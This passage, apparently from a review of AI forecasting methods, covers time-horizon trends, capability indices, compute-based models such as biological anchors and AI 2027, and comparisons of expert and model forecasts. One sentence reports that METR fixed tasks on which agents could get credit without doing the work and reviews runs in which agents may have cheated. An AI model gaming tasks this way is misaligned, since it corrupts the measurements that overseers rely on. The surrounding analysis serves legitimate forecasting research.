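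In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates from such data that agents are 80% reliable on tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. These horizons are 33 and 41 times shorter than benchmarks suggest. He adds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI has grown much more slowly than the benchmark trend, so the gap is widening.

OpenAI's figures seem to show rapid progress and Naam's show slow progress, but they may be consistent. Fitting METR's type of curve through the two success rates for each month, and treating each range of hours as its geometric midpoint, gives this rough picture:

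| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

Agents became much better at long tasks while remaining unreliable at short ones, so the 50% horizon grew quickly and the 80% horizon barely moved. The exact numbers mean little because each curve has only two points and the 80% horizons are far below the shortest task used. But the difference between the trends shows why a forecaster has to choose a success rate before choosing a trend. A company that can discard failed attempts may care about the 50% horizon, while one that can't check the results needs a success rate well above 80%. METR found similar trends at 50% and 80% on its own tasks, but it can't know whether that will hold elsewhere.

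### A smooth index and an abrupt test

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number, using the method that Ho and colleagues applied to 38 of them. It assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the test's difficulty, D:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

The steepness, s, differs from test to test. Estimating all the capabilities and difficulties together makes it possible to compare the scores of two models that took different tests. The best score has risen fairly steadily since 2024, by about 14 or 15 points a year.

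Scores on an individual test can rise sharply within months. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%. In July it was 30%, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the program that connects a model to the games.

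Epoch's formula allows for both patterns. Suppose capability rises steadily by 15 points a year, and s for ARC-AGI-3 is 0.775, the value that matches the March and September scores.

| Months after March 2026 | Rise in capability | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 0.5% |
| 2 | 2.5 points | 3% |
| 4 | 5 points | 20% |
| 6 | 7.5 points | 63% |

Scores rise from 10% to 90% in four and a half months on a test this steep, but take almost three years to do so on one with a steepness of 0.1. The index stays smooth because it includes tests of many difficulty levels, so scores on harder tests start to rise as scores on easier ones reach their maximum.

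This calculation shows only that steady general progress could have produced the jump. Developers may have worked specifically on games of this type once the test was public. The harness also made a large difference, since Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. Nobody could have predicted the September score from the March one, because a single score near zero isn't enough to estimate how difficult a test is or how quickly scores rise with capability.

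### Noticing that the pace has changed

Ho and colleagues found that the index began to rise faster in April 2024. Epoch AI estimates that growth went from about 8 points a year to 15, which agrees with METR's trend. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Eight points a year would then mean a doubling every seven and a half months, and 15 points would mean a doubling every four months.

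Epoch AI dated this break using data up to December 2025, about 20 months after it happened. Some delay is unavoidable, because three months after such a change the best model is less than two points above the old trend, which is easy to mistake for one unusually good model. After a year it is seven points above. Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, that horizons were doubling every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024, but still considered this only modestly faster than the historical rate.

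Reasoning models remain the most likely cause, although OpenAI released the first one, o1-preview, only in September 2024. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, so AI could improve without more training text. A forecaster who extended the scaling laws of 2022 would have missed this source of improvement, because those formulas include only the number of parameters and the amount of training text.

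The trend may have changed again since then. METR staff spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and reported in November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own version of the index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but was very uncertain about this estimate.

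Others have read the same data points differently. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's conclusion but notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no change in the underlying rate. Only the unreleased models make that reading untenable. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, finds that a jump followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits well. The difference matters for a forecast because, unlike a one-time jump, a faster rate keeps compounding.

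The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't responsible, while the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the company told the public the evidence was proprietary and could help competitors. METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real progress.

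### When tests stop measuring

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, came out in January 2025, when the best models scored below 10%. By November 2026, Anthropic claimed a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with access to tools such as web search, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Researchers can continue measuring progress by replacing a saturated test, but this breaks the series of comparable scores, as METR's changes of task set show.

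Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. The model can then score well by remembering answers, so its score overstates how well it would do on new problems. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that leading models had seen some of its problems. Contamination can also create a false upward trend, because each new generation of models learns from more recent web pages, which contain more discussion of the test.

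Flawed questions usually lower scores. If 10% of the questions on a test have wrong answers in the key, a perfect model will appear to stall at 90%, and a forecaster may conclude that progress is slowing. But some flaws raise scores by letting an AI easily get credit without doing the work. In January 2026, METR removed 15 of its tasks and revised 53, mostly because they had this flaw, confusing instructions or incorrect scoring. METR also has people review runs in which an agent may have cheated.

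Even a sound benchmark can fail to predict how people will use AI. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* compared 19 types of business department after the release of GPT-5.6. Use of the most capable models tended to grow faster in departments where AI had improved more at the department's tasks, as measured by a benchmark of office work, but the correlation was only 0.34. With so few departments, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 15% of the time.

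Results on even a good test can only be extrapolated once AI has started to succeed at it. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) argues that trends work well for tasks that AI can already do to some extent and badly for those it can't do at all. It illustrates this with a 2016 table of what AI could do, by the computer scientist Andrew Ng. The table doesn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions about a text, which were among the main uses of AI nine years later but had no scores to plot in 2016.

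Erdil makes the same criticism of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu started with the tasks that language models could already help with, about 20% of the total by wages, and multiplied that share by 23%, the fraction of exposed tasks that Svanberg found would be profitable to automate. His estimate therefore includes the gains from doing those tasks more cheaply but leaves out any tasks that AI becomes able to do later.

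For tasks that AI can't yet do, Erdil prefers to reason from the resources the human brain needs to learn them. Forecasters can also look for harder tests on which AI has just begun to score. On *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a benchmark of demanding professional work in fields such as chip design, law and biology, the best model scored 12%. That is enough to start a trend, but scores can rise quickly. On ARC-AGI-3, they went from near zero to 30% in four months, so a forecaster who waits for several more data points may have little time left to use the trend.

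## Simulating AI development from compute, money and research

AI forecasters have long used Erdil's preferred starting point, the resources a human brain needs to learn. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain and forecast human-level AI for 2010, then later changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg made similar comparisons and forecast it for the late 2020s. Structural AI models build on this comparison by including the spending, chips, algorithms and research that determine how much computing developers can use. Forecasters can therefore use these models to estimate when AI will gain a capability on which every current system scores zero, which they can't do by extending a trend in test scores.

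### Biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, divided the problem into how much training compute transformative AI (TAI) would need and when a developer could afford that much. She defined TAI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

For the first part she used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The most important ones assume a neural network about as powerful as the human brain:

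compute required = operations to run the network for one second × seconds of experience per lesson × number of lessons

The "horizon" is how long the network must act before it is clear whether a change in its behaviour helped. If the horizon is a day instead of a second, training needs 86,400 times as much compute. Cotra tried horizons from seconds to years. Another anchor estimated the total computation in animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, that estimate includes only nematode worms and treats all other animals as a rounding error. Cotra spread 90% of her probability over the anchors and, as Epoch AI explains, kept 10% for the possibility that they were all much too low.

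The second part is a multiplication:

effective compute = spending on the largest training run × operations per dollar × gain from better algorithms

A simplified case shows how the parts combine. Suppose the largest training run so far used 5 × 10^26 operations. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. Reaching 10^30 effective operations then takes

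log(10^30 ÷ (5 × 10^26)) ÷ log(15) = 2.8 years

The table repeats this for other requirements, with made-up probabilities. The last column uses 3.6-fold growth, roughly what Cotra expected.

| Effective operations required | Probability | Years at 15-fold growth | Years at 3.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^28 | 15% | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 10^30 | 25% | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| 10^32 | 25% | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 10^34 | 15% | 6.2 | 13.1 |
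| 10^36 | 10% | 7.9 | 16.7 |
| More, or no amount is enough | 10% | | |

The median forecast is 4.5 years at the faster rate and 9.5 at the slower one.

### One wrong input

Cotra's forecast centred on the early 2050s. By 2022 she had moved her estimate to about 2040, and many forecasters now expect human-level AI even sooner. Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the difference to algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI later estimated 200%, or a tripling each year. Her forecasts of spending and chip prices were quite accurate.

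Suppose TAI needed twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than developers had in 2020. At 3.6-fold annual growth, reaching that level would take 22 years, until about 2042. At the 10.7-fold growth that Epoch AI's figures imply, it would take 12 years, until about 2032. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress gives 8.3-fold growth and a date of 2033.

Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image classification, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 network halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for TAI, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for TAI. Even without that adjustment, her estimate would have been 68% a year. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

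Transformative AI (TAI) hasn't arrived, so a corrected forecast can't yet be called successful just because it is close to current opinion. The threefold figure is also disputed, as the econometric estimates show.

Some critics at the time objected to the structure of Cotra's model instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI risk, expected someone to invent a method too different from existing ones to count as a gain in efficiency. He also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. No such invention has replaced deep learning so far, although his expectation of an earlier date looks better than Cotra's forecast. Her model includes inventions only as part of a smooth rate of algorithmic progress, so it can't show when the next one will arrive.

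### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's 2023 model, the Direct Approach, replaced the brain comparisons with scaling laws. It assumes that if nobody can tell an AI's writing from an expert's, the AI could do the expert's work, at least when that work consists of writing.

Hoffmann's scaling law can be used to estimate how much training compute a model needs for its text to pass as human over a given length. Chinchilla's loss is 0.25 above the unavoidable error, so an ideal judge gains about 0.25 units of evidence from each token. To reach odds of 100 to 1 that a machine wrote a text, the judge needs ln(100), or about 4.6 units, which takes about 19 tokens. Training a model with a hundred times the compute halves the gap, so the judge needs about 37 tokens.

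If each doubling of length requires 100 times as much compute, fooling the ideal judge for a 10,000-token paper takes about 10^42 operations. Human readers are much less perceptive, and if they need 50 times as much text to notice the difference, the requirement falls to about 4 × 10^30 operations. This one assumption about readers therefore changes the estimate by 11 orders of magnitude, or almost ten years if compute grows 15-fold a year.

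The rest of the model resembles Cotra's, and it also doesn't account for AI speeding up research. With Epoch AI's default inputs, the median date for TAI was 2036. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute then replaced some of those inputs with forecasts from a 2022 tournament of 80 superforecasters (people with very good forecasting records) and 89 experts.

| | Epoch AI's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
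|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain from better algorithms | 1.6 to 4.5 times | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Largest current training budget | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Median date for TAI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance of TAI by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |

With different inputs, the same equations give dates 29 years apart. Growth in spending made the most difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress. The ranges aren't strictly comparable, since Epoch AI's are 80% intervals and the others combine the forecasters' median 5th and 95th percentiles. Epoch AI also had newer research, because the tournament ended in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared.

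Later data favour Epoch AI's inputs. Cottier estimates that the cost of the largest training runs grew 2.4-fold (140%) a year, which is above even the top of Epoch AI's range.

The forecasters did not believe the model's results. With the superforecasters' inputs, it gives a 53% chance of TAI by 2070, but in a survey after the tournament their median was 3.75%. For experts the figures were 65% and 16%. Part of the gap may come from the survey's definition of TAI, which required world output to grow by more than 15% in a year. That would require AI to spread through the economy, whereas the model only estimates when someone can train a capable enough system. The forecasters may also have doubted that enough compute would produce such a system at all.

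### Davidson's feedback loop

Cotra's model and the Direct Approach both treat algorithmic progress as independent of how capable AI becomes. Davidson's 2023 model lets AI contribute to research before it can do everything. He divided cognitive work into tasks that need different amounts of effective compute to automate. The model then repeats these steps:

1. Effective compute determines what share of tasks AI can do.
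2. AI does that share of the research on chips and algorithms, so research speeds up.
3. Investors see how valuable AI has become and spend more on it.
4. Better chips, better algorithms and more money raise effective compute.

Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson expected it to take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. The result depends heavily on how much more effective compute the hardest tasks need than the easiest 20%. If they need 10,000 times as much, effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year would take 7.2 years to reach that level. Reaching it in three years would require average growth of almost 22-fold a year.

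Automation adds the most speed when few tasks are left for people. Suppose AI does 20% of the research work at no cost, and people move to the remaining 80%. Research speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. At 90% automation the factor is 10, and at 99% it is 100. If the last few tasks are very hard to automate, research may stay near the lower speeds for a long time.

The feedback moved the median date from Cotra's 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox replaced Davidson's growth rates with Epoch AI's newer ones and got 2030, so updating the inputs moved the date more than adding the feedback did.

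### GATE and the investment decision

Both Cotra and Davidson specify how quickly spending grows, whereas Epoch AI's GATE calculates it.

Each year the simulated economy divides its output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, and research on hardware and software. Effective compute goes partly to training, which determines the tasks AI can do, and partly to running AI workers. Their work raises output, which pays for more chips. The model searches for the pattern of investment that gives people the most valuable consumption over time, given that building very quickly costs more.

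Greenblatt, who spent about three hours reviewing the technical paper, thought GATE handled the reinvestment of AI income in chip factories better than earlier models. With GATE's median settings, AI can do all tasks by 2034.

GATE's investment assumptions are also a weakness. In its basic version, investors know what AI will be worth later, so they spend enormous sums before it has earned much. Real investors can't know this, and they can lose confidence after one disappointing year. GATE is therefore more useful for estimating how much investment would be worthwhile than for predicting what companies will do. Like Davidson's model, it also depends on a guess about how much compute full automation requires.

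### When feedback makes progress accelerate

A loop in which AI improves AI does not always lead to faster and faster progress. The research production function shows why:

growth of A = c × S^λ × A^(−β)

Suppose AI does all the research. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so research effort S is proportional to the level of algorithms A. Replacing S with k × A gives

growth of A = c × k^λ × A^(λ − β)

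If λ is larger than β, growth accelerates as A rises, because the extra researchers outweigh the increasing difficulty of research. If λ is smaller, growth slows even though AI does all the work. In the table, the first doubling of A takes one year.

| λ | β | Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 7% longer than the one before | 13.9 years |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | The same time | 10 years |
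| 0.4 | 0.32 | 5% less time | 7.9 years |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 28% less time | 3.4 years |

The third row uses GATE's typical values. Taken literally, the last row implies infinitely many doublings within 3.5 years. No real process could do that, so the equation must stop being accurate at some point.

The calculation also assumes that AI researchers need only chips to run on. If experiment chips account for half of research effort on a logarithmic scale, and their number stays fixed, S rises only with the square root of A. The condition becomes λ ÷ 2 > β, which GATE's values no longer satisfy, so each doubling takes 9% longer than the one before.

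### Are today's loops strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop in September 2026. They defined self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up without growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. In their model, as in the equation above, automating all AI research does not guarantee such acceleration. To test for it, they multiplied three quantities and checked whether the product exceeded 1.

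- The return to research is 1, because they assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year.
- The response of capability to algorithms is about 6.5. A tripling of algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- The response of research to capability is how much each extra point on the index raises research productivity.

The product exceeds 1 only if each point raises research productivity by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues used reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work to estimate that each point had raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. The product is therefore about 0.6, which is too low for self-sustaining acceleration.

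These percentages compound. If the index rises by 15 points in a year, a gain of 9% per point makes researchers 3.6 times as productive, and a gain of 15% per point makes them 8 times as productive.

The conclusion could easily be wrong. Using Epoch AI's tenfold estimate for algorithms and data together doubles the return to research and raises the product to about 1.2. But research effort may have been growing faster than threefold a year, which would lower its return and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

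The evidence on productivity is also weak because staff mostly estimated their own gains. These estimates were 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey of technical workers and about 4 times at Anthropic. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even a product above 1 may not last. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI eliminated that process's compute use, the total would only halve, and the other process would then limit progress. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary acceleration a growth spurt. AI might also become much better at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the results, without improving as quickly at other work.

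METR's later finding of faster progress at Anthropic does not settle the question, because the company's chips, staff and spending were growing too.

### AI 2027 and its critic

The most widely read forecast of such a loop is *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent. A supplement contained simulations of when a "superhuman coder" might arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's programming work 30 times as fast and as cheaply. In the story, it arrives in March 2027. None of its authors considered 2027 the median date, but they thought it was plausible.

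One of the simulations extended METR's 80% time horizon from 15 minutes. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to a curve on which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. A computational physicist who writes as titotal pointed out that all the doublings together, however many there are, take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

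The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in less than four years, wherever it starts. The table shows that the other inputs matter little on such a curve.

| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Months if each doubling takes 4.5 months | Months if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 206 | 45 |

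The requirements of 1.5 months and 10 years come from the two main forecasters, Nikola Jurkovic and Eli Lifland. On the accelerating curve, the difference between the two requirements changes the date by less than eight months. The choice of 10% affects the date far more, but the original simulation included no uncertainty about it.

The simulation then added a speed-up from AI doing research. titotal ran this part backwards and found it implied that research had become 66% faster since 2022, while Jurkovic had estimated 3 to 30%. For the supplement's other model, the authors said they had fitted a curve to benchmark scores, but the code used a date they had chosen themselves. A widely shared graph came from neither model.

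To show how little the data constrained the forecast, titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 measurements equally well. The horizon becomes infinite by 2030 on one curve and reaches a few months by then on the other.

Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo accepted several corrections, including the one about the graph, and paid titotal a $500 reward. They defended the accelerating curve, arguing that someone who can reliably do a one-year project may need few new skills to do a two-year one, and that an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would arguably have no finite horizon. They also maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and asked critics to offer a better model. Lifland agreed that the number of freely chosen inputs was a reason to distrust the forecast.

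The arguments for acceleration make some of it plausible, but they don't support a particular figure such as 10%. The critique doesn't rule out 2027 either. Some of the curves titotal drew to illustrate the uncertainty reach the milestone within a year, and another never does.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the same team released a replacement, the AI Futures Model. It has three stages:

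1. The model extends METR's time horizons until AI can do all of a leading project's coding. Progress depends on effective compute, which grows with chips, researchers and the help AI gives them.
2. AI improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, until it equals the best human researcher.
3. AI does all the research, and progress depends on whether its research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

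The third stage depends on another version of the condition that λ must exceed β. With the team's median inputs, improvements in taste alone don't meet it, because each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last.

The model gave a median of about 2032 for a superhuman coder, compared with 2027 or 2028 for its predecessor. The team explained the largest version of the shift, about five years:

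| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | 2 years |
| Revised inputs, mainly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years came from time horizons growing more slowly than the old model predicted. The rest came mostly from changes to the model. The old version ignored diminishing returns, which is like setting β to zero. In that version, if AI doubled the speed of research, progress would run twice as fast forever, however difficult further improvements became. The old code also had an error that exaggerated how much AI would help.

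Forecasters who agree on the model can still disagree on the date. Lifland's inputs gave a median of late 2030 for full automation of coding. He moved it to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of data, with an 80% range from 2027 to 2085. Kokotajlo's inputs gave 2029, which he moved to 2030. With a steady trend instead of an accelerating one, Kokotajlo's result moved from 2029 to 2034. If the steady trend had a doubling time of four months, the result was 2030.

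The model does not include the automation of chip design, chip production or the wider economy. Lifland thought such automation could make the later stages faster than in the simulations.

In January 2026 the team corrected an error in the model, which made its forecast dates slightly later. In April the team adopted a shorter doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months and moved its forecasts earlier. The April change came from new data, unlike most of the December shift.

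### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions for people to check it before 2027. Early in 2026 its authors compared the predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They found that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the descriptive predictions were roughly on schedule.

The superhuman coder was predicted for March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would take 35 months and arrive in about March 2028. However, the story assumes that progress accelerates, so early delays could also delay AI's help with later research.

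The grade covers less than a year, combines very different measures, and comes from the people who made the forecast. It also applies to the scenario, where events happen earlier than in the authors' median forecasts, so it doesn't show whether the simulations were well calibrated. But a scenario that had badly misjudged the direction of AI development would probably have scored worse.

### Open to correction, or falsely precise?

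People who build these models argue that everyone who plans for AI relies on some forecast, and that a model at least makes the assumptions visible. Crox could update Davidson's model because its growth rates were separate numbers, and titotal could find the flaws in the *AI 2027* simulations because their code was public. An expert's unexplained guess of 2027 could not have been examined so closely.

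Critics reply that the equations make guesses look like measurements. A reader who sees thousands of simulations and a smooth probability curve may not realise that the forecasters chose the key inputs by intuition. Adding detail can make this worse, since each new part needs more inputs, few of which have good data. Cold Takes, which explained Cotra's method to general readers, said that its complexity made it less reliable and rated it less trustworthy than models of how an epidemic spreads, but still considered it the best method available.

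Showing a range only partly solves the problem. Cotra let readers change her inputs, yet her model gave less than a 10% chance of TAI arriving as early as many forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, noticed in 2022 that this was partly because the model used single values for algorithmic progress and falling chip prices, so its range left out uncertainty about both. Letting those inputs vary would have widened the range, but it wouldn't have allowed for errors in the equations.

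For that reason, Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test these models as thoroughly as climate and economic models. So far, volunteers and the forecasters themselves have done much of the checking. The *AI 2027* forecasters graded their own scenario, and one of them, Scott Alexander, wrote the Astral Codex Ten review of Cotra's model.

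## Models and experts compared on the same questions

To test whether a model forecasts better than experts, researchers need forecasts from both on the same question, from the same starting date, and a known outcome. Such paired forecasts are rare for AI development. Researchers have come closest to this test with energy technologies, because experts have made dated cost forecasts since the 2000s and the actual costs are now on record.

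### Energy costs in 2019

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, scored expert and model forecasts against what energy technologies cost in 2019. The expert forecasts came from elicitations that various teams ran between 2007 and 2016. For the model forecasts, the researchers applied four methods to the data available at each past starting date. Some methods project cost from time, as generalised Moore's law does, and others from cumulative installed capacity, as Wright's law does. Six technologies had enough data for both kinds of forecast. *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research service, lists them as nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two types of electrolyser, a device that splits water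 with electricity.

The models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the actual 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' medians were also closer to that cost for five of the six technologies.

The result for the medians is weaker than it sounds. If models and experts were equally good and the six cases were independent, models would do better in at least five of them about 11% of the time. But the cases are not independent, since the two kinds of wind power share suppliers and policies. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from one of the institutes involved, reports that the researchers caution against concluding that models beat experts in most cases.

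The models also had an advantage. The experts made their forecasts in advance, whereas the researchers calculated the models' forecasts afterwards, when they knew how far solar prices had fallen. They used only earlier data, but knowing the outcome could have influenced which methods they chose to test. The advantage was probably small in this case, because Farmer, Lafond and others had already tested similar methods on dozens of unrelated products.

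The difference in ranges matters more for planning. Suppose an expert and a model both forecast a cost of $100, and the actual cost is $60. That cost falls outside the expert's 90% range if it runs from $75 to $130, but inside the model's if it runs from $45 to $220. The width of a model's range is based on the size of past errors, whereas an expert has to imagine how the forecast could be wrong. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that reviews of past expert forecasts often find serious overconfidence. In forecasts for 2030, Meng and colleagues again found narrower ranges from experts than from models. How often outcomes fall within the models' ranges can't alone show whether those ranges were wider than necessary.

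### When both miss in the same direction

Every method produced median forecasts for 2019 that were too high for five of the six technologies. CORDIS suggests that new climate policies and market forces changed how quickly costs fell, which would be a structural break.

Onshore wind shows how such a break can make a cost-curve forecast wrong. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* estimates that each doubling of capacity had recently cut the cost of wind energy by 35 to 46%, two to four times the long-term rate. If the long-term rate is 13% and the recent one is 40%, two doublings reduce cost to 76% of its starting level at the long-term rate and to 36% at the recent one. Someone who applied Wright's law correctly to the historical record would have been far too pessimistic.

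Experts also missed the change. With five more years of data, wind specialists surveyed in 2020 expected costs decades ahead to be 50% lower than specialists had predicted in the 2015 survey, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*.

Expert forecasts of battery prices were further off. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* describes a database of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks, which together put battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Packs reached that price in 2024. The paper instead proposes a learning curve in which cost falls 28% with each doubling of cumulative production, and forecasts $27 by 2050.

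That forecast also contains a judgement. If the price falls 28% with each doubling of production, it takes four doublings to go from $100 to $27. Production has been growing by 60% a year, and at that pace four doublings would take about six years, so the price would reach $27 around 2030. The 2050 date therefore assumes that growth slows down a lot. That assumption is sensible, because no industry can grow by 60% a year for decades, but it doesn't come from the fitted curve.

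Ajay Gambhir, a climate researcher at Imperial College London, offered a social explanation for the experts' caution in an interview with Quartz. He said they risk ridicule if they forecast an 80% fall in cost within ten years, even though solar power has already had one. But he also warned that prices could stop falling, and solar panel prices did rise in early 2021 when polysilicon, the panels' main raw material, became scarce.

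### Whether something will happen, and when

Energy costs are a narrow test, because the technologies already existed. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, 2013) covered a much wider range of technological predictions and considered nine features that might affect accuracy. Only two made a statistically significant difference. Shorter-range forecasts were more accurate, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones.

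Methods that drew on experts did better on another measure, producing the most forecasts whose events occurred. Fye concludes that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

Part of this division may come from the questions people choose. Forecasters use trend models when they already have a series of measurements, which exists mainly for technologies that work. People also ask experts the harder question of whether an untried idea will succeed. Experts can raise their success rate by making only safe predictions, such as that cars will become more efficient, which is correct but uninformative. Researchers would have to give both methods the same questions to separate skill from the choice of questions.

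Fye found that forecasters overestimated waiting times about as often as they underestimated them, so the pessimism in the energy data doesn't hold for forecasts in general. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but the reason was unclear from the data. In 2018, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti asked specialists to grade predictions from the 1990s about military technology around 2020. By those grades, overall accuracy was quite high. Similarly, predictions about gathering and processing information did better than those about physical effects such as weapons and armour. The study didn't compare the predictions with a model's, so it shows that experts can forecast some technologies decades ahead, but not that they do so better than a trend would.

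For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 specialists in politics and economics. He compared them with simple rules, such as assuming that recent change would continue, and with formal statistical models. The specialists did not clearly beat the simple rules in any field, and the statistical models did better than both. Tetlock's questions covered topics such as elections and growth rates, where past data exist, and he didn't test whether a rule can predict an invention.

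Studies of Delphi panels compare ways of combining expert judgments rather than comparing experts with models. In a 2001 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups beat a simple average of separate answers in 12 of 16 studies, lost in two and tied in two. An organiser who has decided to use experts therefore has some reason to let them exchange arguments anonymously. But if all the members share an outdated picture of a technology, further rounds may only bring their forecasts closer together without making them more accurate.

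### Asking AI researchers for a date

Most early forecasts of human-level AI came from individuals who volunteered them. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 such predictions and found that more than a third placed human-level AI between 15 and 25 years after the prediction. Experts' predictions closely resembled both those of non-experts and earlier predictions that had already failed.

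AI Impacts tried to get a more representative view by surveying researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Alexander reports the 2016 results in *Through a Glass Darkly*, and Sarma and colleagues report those for 2022 and 2023.

| Survey | Median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median date for full automation of all occupations |
|---|---|---|
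| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The two questions should have similar answers. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do the tasks that make up every occupation. Yet the answers were 77 years apart in 2016 and 69 years apart in 2023. Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by saying that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines. The wording that Alexander quotes doesn't support this, because it is about when people *could* build such machines for any occupation. More likely, respondents had no settled view, and thinking about particular jobs made automation seem harder.

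The form of a question also affected the answers. In 2016, respondents who were asked for the year when AI would have a 50% chance of matching people at a certain image-recognition task said 2020. When the survey instead asked for the probability that AI would do this by 2026, the answer was 50%.

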